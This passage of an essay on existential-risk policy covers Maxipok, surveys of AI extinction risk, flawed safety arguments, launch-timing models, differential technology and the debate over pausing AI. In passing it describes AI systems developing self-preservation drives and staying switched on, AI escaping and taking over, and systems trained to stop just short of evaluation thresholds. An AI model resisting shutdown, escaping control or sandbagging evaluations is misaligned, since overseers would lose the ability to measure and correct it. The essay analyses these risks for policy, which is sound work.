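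Viatopia is closer to Bostrom's view than one might expect from the argument over Maxipok. In his 2013 email, Bostrom wrote that people with different values might converge on a promising aim, a civilisation that can be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty well where possible and to find compromises where it is not. Both proposals leave the final choice to people who will know more than we do. But two governments could agree to build such a society and still disagree about who is wise enough to guide it.

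The table applies each proposal to the strong world government.

| Aim | What we have to estimate | Should governments unite? |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | The risk of existential catastrophe | Yes |
| Max-PS | The risk that civilisation ends | Yes |
| Beckstead's principle | All lasting effects | No |
| Grand challenges | Which decisions matter most | The choice matters, but the threshold doesn't settle it |
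| Survival and flourishing | The risk, and the value of surviving | No |
| Viatopia | How well society could steer itself | Probably not, given the loss of diversity |

The proposals that avoid Maxipok's mistake also require us to know more. Before governments could reject the union on these grounds, someone would have to judge how much worse it would make every later century, and be confident enough in that judgement to accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

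Many people who work on the long-term future now seem willing to make judgements like this. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, sees a significant shift in focus over the last few years towards AI risks other than extinction. She suggests that progress on alignment, the speed of AI development and concerns about American government may explain the shift, but she has seen little discussion of the reasons for it in terms of the very long run. Because social influences could also explain it, she is unsure how much it should change anyone's mind. In *Discussion Thread*, from a forum debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, one participant suspected that improving the future is not much harder than preventing extinction. If so, Maxipok leaves out some of the best opportunities we have.

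## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

A government that followed Maxipok would have less to estimate than one that followed any rival principle, because it could ignore how good each okay future would be. But it would still need to know whether the probability of catastrophe was rising or falling, and it couldn't learn this by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened. Suppose a policy is meant to cut the risk from 10 per cent a century to 9 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is 91 per cent if the policy works and 90 per cent if it doesn't, so survival would be almost no evidence of whether it had worked.

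### A probability that depends on evidence

Probability in Bostrom's sense depends on the evidence people have, so it can change when nothing else in the world does. Astronomers may give a newly discovered asteroid a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the Earth, then rule out a collision after a month of observations. The risk in this sense has fallen to almost nothing, although the asteroid was always going to miss.

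The estimated probability of catastrophe is an awkward target because it rises when an agency discovers a real danger. If ministers judged the agency by that figure alone, its staff would have a reason not to look for dangers.

Betting odds are often a good guide to what well-informed people believe, but Bostrom noted in 2002 that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect the winnings. Forecasting websites have the same problem. On Metaculus, where people compete for points, the average forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 is about 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because losing points would not matter to a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival.

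History gives some help in estimating natural risks. Ord argues that because humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. If it had been 1 per cent per century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. One difficulty with this argument is that people can only look back on a history that they survived, however unlikely their survival was.

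The historical record is much too short to estimate the risk from dangers that people create. If the annual risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1 per cent since 1945, we would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one until now. If it had been 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 92 per cent. Our survival is therefore evidence for the lower figure by a ratio of only about two to one. There is no record for technologies not yet built.

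### Estimates from 2002 to 2020

Early estimates mostly came from personal judgement. In July 2008, the organisers of an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks asked participants for their best guesses, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the answers. The table compares the survey's result with three other well-known figures.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Method |
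|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Existential disaster | Personal judgement |
| Stern Review, 2006 | 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century | Extinction | Assumption used to set a discount rate |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 19% | Extinction before 2100 | Median of an informal poll |
| Ord, 2020 | One in six | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Personal judgement, one danger at a time |

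Bostrom thought in 2002 that putting the probability of existential catastrophe below 25 per cent would be misguided. The Stern Review assumed, rather than measured, a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction. If that rate held for 10,000 years, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving that long.

The people polled in Oxford gave median estimates of extinction risk of 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 per cent for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent for the worst natural one. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people tend to rate a danger as more probable when they see a list of its possible causes. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be more worried than other experts.

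Ord's figure is easier to examine because he explains some of its parts. Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction* recounts that, for AI, he started from a typical expert view of a 50 per cent chance that it would surpass human intelligence this century. He multiplied this by a 20 per cent chance that humanity would not survive the transition in control of its future, which gives 10 per cent. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent and keeping the second gives 18 per cent for AI alone, which is more than Ord's total for all dangers combined.

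Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he says they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed the main dangers and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These directions would be useful to an agency, but it couldn't tell from them whether the total risk had risen or fallen.

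### What forecasters think now

Recent surveys mostly concern AI. In the largest, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI will one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. This is fairly close to the definition of existential catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question.

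In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to estimate the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's summary, gives separate results for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

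| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Anything kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 15% |

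The true existential risk could be higher or lower than the panel's figures, even if those figures are exactly right, because the panel answered a different question. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, but the survivors would very probably recover, and under Maxipok the outcome would then be okay. A machine takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would be an existential catastrophe, but the panel's question does not cover it.

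Other surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. The middle 90 per cent of the AI researchers' answers run from 0 to 70 per cent, and the mean is 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth says 90, the median is 1 and the mean is 9.9, and a government can't tell from the answers which to use. Averaging more experts' answers may not help much either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make so many extreme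 errors that the average of their errors may never converge.

The AI models' estimates are much closer together, with the middle 90 per cent between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, which would make their agreement less impressive than if they had reached their answers independently. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw promise in using AI models to simulate experts, because the results can closely match human ones. But where nobody can check the human estimates, models that match them closely may only be reproducing their mistakes.

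The estimate depends at least as much on who is surveyed as on which average is reported. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of 40 to 60 per cent, whereas AI researchers had answered nearly the same question with 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

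Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that simply asking researchers about extinction steers them towards taking it seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that results held up across four wordings and that nearly everyone who took the survey answered the questions on extinction. This is a good reply to the charge that a few worried people produced the result, but a weaker one to the complaint about steering, since all four wordings raised the same possibility.

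### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from 10 to 99.9 per cent, but notes that many experts give no deadline and that some mean extinction while others mean permanent disempowerment. Sources can also differ on one person's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* puts it at about 50 per cent.

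People also disagree about how fast AI will advance, so their estimates of the risk can differ even when they agree about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would be. Two forecasters might both accept the panel's medians of 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, their overall estimates are 9.2 and 2.8 per cent.

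Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always switch it off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least worried also knew the least about such ideas.

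Field suggests that better explanations of these concepts would help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so they may have been worried before they learned the concepts. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a single fellowship, so it is risky to generalise from the size of the gap.

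Some disputes concern what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the arguments of the investor Marc Andreessen, who says the case for existential risk has no testable content, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes how an AI could escape and kill everyone. If Andreessen won't accept a chain of reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist yet, adding detail to it won't persuade him.

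We might hope to settle the matter by trusting whoever has predicted best so far. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and the rest superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The experts' estimates of the risk from AI were roughly ten times as high. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the institute compared the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

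Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, and individual forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on existential risk. Accurately predicting how quickly AI will learn mathematics does not guarantee accurately predicting what it will do afterwards.

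### When the analysis is wrong

For some dangers, scientists can calculate a probability instead of polling people, and the results are often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the scientists' argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the argument being sound. The probability we need is:

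*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose physicists calculate that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose we also think there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, which is nearly all of the total risk and makes that total about a hundred times what the physicists calculated.

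| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is one | Total, when the calculated risk is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers do not warrant retraction. The second number, the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we often have very little idea what it should be.

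An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

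A safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, shows how easily such errors can survive review. Physicists had calculated a risk below two in a billion per year that the machine would turn the Earth into "strange matter". The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. They had in fact made a mistake, because they reasoned from the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural collisions without considering that observers can exist only where their planet has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this. The correction lowered the estimate to less than one in a trillion, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would go down.

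One physicist suggested odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. Several independent arguments for safety give more assurance than one argument with an even smaller estimate. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The collider's defenders offered several arguments, but some relied on the same physics and could have failed together.

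Ord and colleagues argue that it is still reasonable to drop a pencil, even though any proof that it is safe might be mistaken, because without some plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They also consider the chance that their own argument is mistaken. Suppose scientists calculate a risk at one in a billion and Ord and colleagues would raise it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the scientists' figure should be accepted as it stands, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

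None of this is a reason to raise an estimate like Ord's one in six, because an estimate that is already high could easily be either too high or too low.

### What an agency could track instead

If an agency can't measure the probability of catastrophe, it might measure things that seem to go with it, such as near misses and small accidents. Impacts by small meteors, for example, help astronomers estimate how often large ones will strike. If a biologists' model predicts 10 laboratory escapes in a decade and inspectors count 50, the model is wrong, and its prediction about much worse escapes is probably wrong too. However, a falling count doesn't necessarily mean that catastrophe has become less likely. Staff may have become afraid to report accidents, or careless laboratories may have closed while one careful laboratory has begun work on a germ that could kill everyone.

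Safety margins are harder to hide, but they can fail if the analysis behind them is wrong. If planners at Castle Bravo had prepared for an explosion of 12 megatons, 50 per cent above the highest prediction, they would still have been unprepared for the actual yield. Similarly, doubling a country's vaccine stockpile would increase its apparent safety margin but would not help against an engineered virus that the vaccine didn't match.

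For AI, an agency could set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards when a system crosses one. One advantage is that testers can examine a system before its release. But developers might train systems to stop just short of a threshold, or testers might fail to draw out everything a system can do. The number of systems recorded as crossing the threshold could then fall while the danger grew. The olympiad forecasts also suggest that systems may reach a threshold sooner than expected.

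Time to respond may be the most useful of these measures, because it covers dangers nobody has thought of. In the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But an agency has to compare the time it needs with the time it has. Suppose it cuts the time it needs to contain an outbreak from 60 days to 30, while new techniques cut the time before an outbreak becomes unstoppable from 90 days to 20. The agency used to have 30 days to spare and is now 10 days too late, even though it works twice as fast.

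Using several measures makes each one harder to game, but someone must decide how to combine them. If near misses fall by half and response time gets slightly worse, an agency that hoped to avoid judging how much each contributes to the probability of catastrophe must still do so to say whether the country is safer.

### Acting on unreliable numbers

There is a strong case against using estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe in policy. Nobody can check them, experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and we have not been able to tell whom to believe from their success at short-range forecasting. People can also come to trust a published figure more than they should, as later forecasters move their estimates towards it and AI models repeat it.

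*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A minister who refuses to estimate the risk from AI and then declines to fund safety research has still judged the risk too small, or the research too unpromising, to justify the money. Because she hasn't written that judgement down, nobody can test it by changing one of its parts, as they can with Ord's estimate of 10 per cent.

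This reply justifies making estimates, but not trusting any one of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that when researchers can't estimate the probability precisely, they can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under all plausible conditions. Similarly, a government can work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost.

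Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk from AI, and a government would accept its cost for a cut in risk of at least 0.1 percentage points. The programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is well above this, and the decision would be the same even if that estimate were 20 times too high. Now suppose that halving the risk would require halting a valuable technology, which the government would accept only for a cut of at least 4 percentage points. The risk would then have to be above 8 per cent, so the halt would be worthwhile on the researchers' mean estimate of 16.2 per cent but not on their median.

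## Delaying or reordering dangerous technologies

Delaying a valuable technology is a loss even for someone who cares only about the very long run, because it postpones the good the technology would have done. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated this loss on the total view and found it enormous, but argued that even a slight reduction in existential risk would justify it. People who follow Maxipok can use this argument to support slowing down a dangerous technology, but only if the delay reduces total existential risk, and some delays would increase it.

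### The price of a delay

Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology could support ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once. Each century of delay in settling these stars would then mean losing 10²³ lives of ordinary length, or more than ten trillion lives every second. If minds can run on computers, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

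Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these figures seem to favour developing it as fast as possible. In a comparison that Beckstead later revised, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, because such a delay loses only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future. People today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades.

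The acceptable delay is slightly longer if the chance of success is well below 100 per cent, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where we would have failed anyway. Raising the chance from 80 to 81 per cent, for example, would justify a delay of about 12 million years. The acceptable delay also depends on how long the future would last. If civilisation would survive for only a million years after settling space, a gain of one percentage point would justify a delay of about 10,000 years.

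However, the calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong during the delay. With the 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction that the Stern Review assumed, humanity would have practically no chance of surviving for ten million years. Waiting ten years would reduce the chance of survival by about one percentage point. So at that level of risk, a one-point improvement in safety justifies a delay of about ten years.

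Delaying dangerous technologies for ever would not avoid existential catastrophe either, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one. Under Maxipok, a permanent ban on every dangerous technology would therefore be worse than developing one that had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### When to stop waiting

*Astronomical Waste* compares speed with safety but does not say when a dangerous technology has become safe enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a way to decide. It distinguishes state risks, which we face as long as we remain vulnerable, from transition risks, which we face when we try to leave that state. A superintelligent system might kill everyone when we launch it, but if it works, it could protect us from engineered diseases, nuclear war and hostile AI.

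Let *h* be the background risk of existential catastrophe each year before launch, and let *s*(*t*) be the one-time risk of launching in year *t*. If a successful launch ends the background risk, the chance of an okay outcome is:

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *s*(*t*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until launch, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch itself. Waiting a little longer increases *P* as long as:

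(yearly fall in *s*) / (1 − *s*) > *h*

We divide by 1 − *s* because a catastrophe during the wait costs us only the futures in which the launch would have succeeded.

Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent and falling by one percentage point a year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The left side is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times the background risk, so we should wait. The table shows the chance of an okay outcome for different launch dates. In the last column, safety researchers make no more progress after the fifth year, and the launch risk stays at 5 per cent.

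| Years before launch | Safety work continues | Safety work stalls after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 90.4% |

If safety research continues, the best time to launch is after ten years, when the launch risk reaches zero. If it stalls for good, we should launch after five. But if researchers would eventually resume progress at the old rate, it would be worth waiting through a stall of up to about 46 years to remove the last 5 per cent of risk. We can use the inequality only to judge whether a slightly longer wait would help, so we also need some idea of whether safety research will recover.

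The easiest problems usually get solved first, so a real launch risk is unlikely to fall steadily to zero. The essay considers a risk that falls by a tenth of its current value each year. With the same background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches about 1 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 10 per cent, it takes about 22 years to fall that far, and launching then gives a 97 per cent chance of an okay outcome.

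If the launch risk were stuck at 90 per cent and the background risk could never fall, the model implies that we would do best to launch immediately, because any constant background risk eventually destroys humanity. This is hard to accept, because without a launch humanity would survive for another thousand years on average, which most people would surely prefer to a 90 per cent chance of dying now. Those thousand years count for almost nothing in the model because it gives negligible value to everything before a successful launch.

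It also assumes that we have no other way to reduce the background risk. If better vaccines and arms treaties could reduce it to almost nothing, we could safely wait much longer. If a superintelligent system would remove only half of the background risk, only that half should count against waiting.

### When somebody else will launch first

If a developer waits, a less careful rival may launch first. In the first example, suppose that the rival's launch would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival has a 2 per cent chance of launching in the next year, the careful developer should still wait, because waiting raises the chance of an okay outcome from 90 to about 90.5 per cent. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of launching, waiting lowers the chance of an okay outcome to about 88.8 per cent. The developer should stop waiting when the rival's chance of launching is above roughly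 4 per cent.

This is the usual argument for racing, and it may be sound for one developer but disastrous for all of them. Each may believe the others are less careful and launch sooner for fear of being overtaken. By the same calculation, a treaty that reduced the rival's chance of launching from 10 to 2 per cent would make waiting worthwhile again.

Governments may also launch too early because they care more about their own survival than humanity's. Suppose the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, and a government fears a 1 per cent annual chance of its own destruction. By the same formula, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 per cent. Publishing a safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent could then increase existential risk by persuading this government to launch.

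The background risk may also rise during a long delay, because people keep inventing other things. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence by one more year might well reduce the total risk, but that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not. AI safety research will bring diminishing returns, and at some point the reduction in AI risk from each extra year will be smaller than the risk that somebody invents another dangerous technology in that time, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. We therefore have to consider the order in which technologies arrive as well as their dates.

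### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection comes first. Bostrom named the idea in 2002. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines that eat the biosphere may be enough to end civilisation. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

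In biotechnology, for example, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Useful and dangerous research are not always easy to separate. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the research. A government that wanted to slow down weapons and speed up pest control would have had trouble deciding beforehand whether to delay or promote this project.

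Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early. He accepted that it could be dangerous, but said we would have to face those dangers eventually whatever we did. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could advise governments and help develop defences against nanotechnology more quickly. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless we thought it important to reach superintelligence by copying human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

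Even if we must face superintelligence eventually, the best order depends on whether delay would make it safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if we develop it without help and 2 per cent if a superintelligence helps us. The chance of surviving both is then about 78 per cent (0.8 × 0.98) if superintelligence comes first and 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology does, which supports Bostrom's order. But if researchers used the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, putting nanotechnology first would give us an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9).

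*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) judges whether a technology is protective by asking whether wide access to it would help defenders or attackers more. It recommends spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that would let attackers cause a catastrophe. By this test, many uses of AI are dangerous. An engineered virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and the operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut the systems down.

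*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues, more hopefully, that governments and companies may be able to build defences from a new discovery before anyone turns it into a weapon. Developing a discovery into a working technology takes a long time and usually needs a large, skilled team. At its peak, the atomic bomb project employed about one in 1,000 American workers. Governments and companies can organise and pay for such teams more easily than terrorists can. This advantage would shrink if AI agents could do the work of a large team for anyone with access to them.

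Defences can also create dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of technological progress will raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, and recommends developing protective technologies in response. But it warns that a military power might attack its rivals before they developed defences strong enough to end its advantage. Peaceful technologies can be harmful too, when used on a large enough scale. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, the planet would eventually warm by tens of degrees.

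An even greater difficulty is that defences have to work against every danger that could end civilisation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies for this reason, though it accepts that they could remove some of the risks. If there were ten independent ways to destroy civilisation and we had a 95 per cent chance of blocking each, we would have only a 60 per cent chance of blocking them all. That might still be much better than no defences, but we would probably need to restrict some technologies as well.

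### Precautionary principles

Many laws and treaties already call for governments to take precautions before they have proof of harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes how widely their wording varies. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes much further by putting the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out a risky activity.

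Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts acting on a small chance of disaster, but he objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he says "leads in no direction at all". It forbids us to create a risk, but regulation and inaction create risks too. He thinks the strong version seems useful only because people overlook some of these dangers. They notice the harm a new technology might do more readily than the benefits they would lose without it, and they wrongly assume that nature is benign.

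The burden of proof matters when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a regulator won't allow the launch of a superintelligent system until its developer proves that the risk is below one in a million. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, reaching that standard takes about 109 years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is about 10 per cent. The strict standard would therefore leave us no safer than launching at once, whereas waiting only until the risk fell to 1 per cent would cut the total risk to about 3 per cent.

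Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two narrower principles. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies option value to regulation. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic.

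The table compares these principles in a case where launching a technology and delaying it could both lead to an existential catastrophe.

| Principle | What it requires | What follows when both choices are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Do not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction | Governments may act against either danger |
| Wingspread | The person proposing an activity must show it is safe | No launch, unless delay also counts as an activity |
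| Irreversible harm | Pay to keep the power to prevent the harm | Delay, if it can be ended later |
| Catastrophic harm | Take special care to avoid the worst case | Unclear, since both choices have the same worst case |
| Maxipok | Make an okay outcome as likely as possible | Choose whichever has the lower total risk |

Maxipok gives an answer whenever we can estimate and compare the two risks, but not otherwise. It doesn't put the burden of proof on either side. Bostrom thought the core wisdom of the precautionary principle was to treat something as risky if we don't know that it is safe. He warned that stronger versions, such as rules about who must prove what, can easily become too simple.

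Legal arguments about AI now depend on this question. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle could in theory require governments to regulate the threat of extinction from AI, even though scientists dispute whether that threat exists. It notes that opponents of regulation cite the same dispute as a reason to ignore calls for action. But disagreement about whether a danger exists doesn't justify treating its probability as zero. The dispute alone also doesn't show that a halt would be safer than careful development.

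### The argument over pausing AI

In 2026, slowing AI became a serious proposal within the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. According to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), one of his reasons was that AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

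These arguments depend on what researchers do with the extra time. In the deployment model, safety researchers work on a system that stays the same, so the launch risk falls as they make progress. If a company delays a release but uses the time to build a much more capable system, the launch risk may rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, addresses this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He says developers need progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it.

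*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses an earlier model of Carlsmith's to argue that racing makes safety research harder. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers have less time to use that level's AI systems to make the next ones safe. Competition also shifts people and AI systems from safety work to improving capabilities. A pause therefore helps most if companies use the added time, and their best AI systems, for safety research.

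The case for waiting is strongest for people who think the danger is great. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all at about 50 per cent. If that were the risk of launching now, and the background risk were 0.1 per cent a year, waiting would be worth it even if safety work reduced the launch risk by only 0.06 percentage points a year. At these odds, slow safety research is a weak objection to a pause, provided that nobody else launches first.

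*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government help. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, while the level of AI that people can safely handle rises at a fixed rate. In one possible pattern, the follower always races, while the leader goes some distance past the safe level and then pauses until that level or its rival catches up. But if the companies discount the future in a certain way and start out even, the only stable result is for both to race forever. This can happen even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can, so faster safety research may not be enough to end a race.

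*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a race with different kinds of pauses. The leader starts six months ahead, and the two columns differ in how long AI is assumed to take to reach its full power at top speed.

| What the developers do | Chance of global catastrophe if this takes 18 months | If it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, at the best moment | 29% | 49% |
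| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The model's builders chose some of the risk levels in advance and fitted other values to match them, so these results are useful for comparing options but are not forecasts. A pause by both developers is much the safest option. A pause by the leader alone still removes more than a third of the risk, which counts against the common claim that no company can usefully slow down by itself. However, the leader can't pause for long, because the follower overtakes it after about 12 months.

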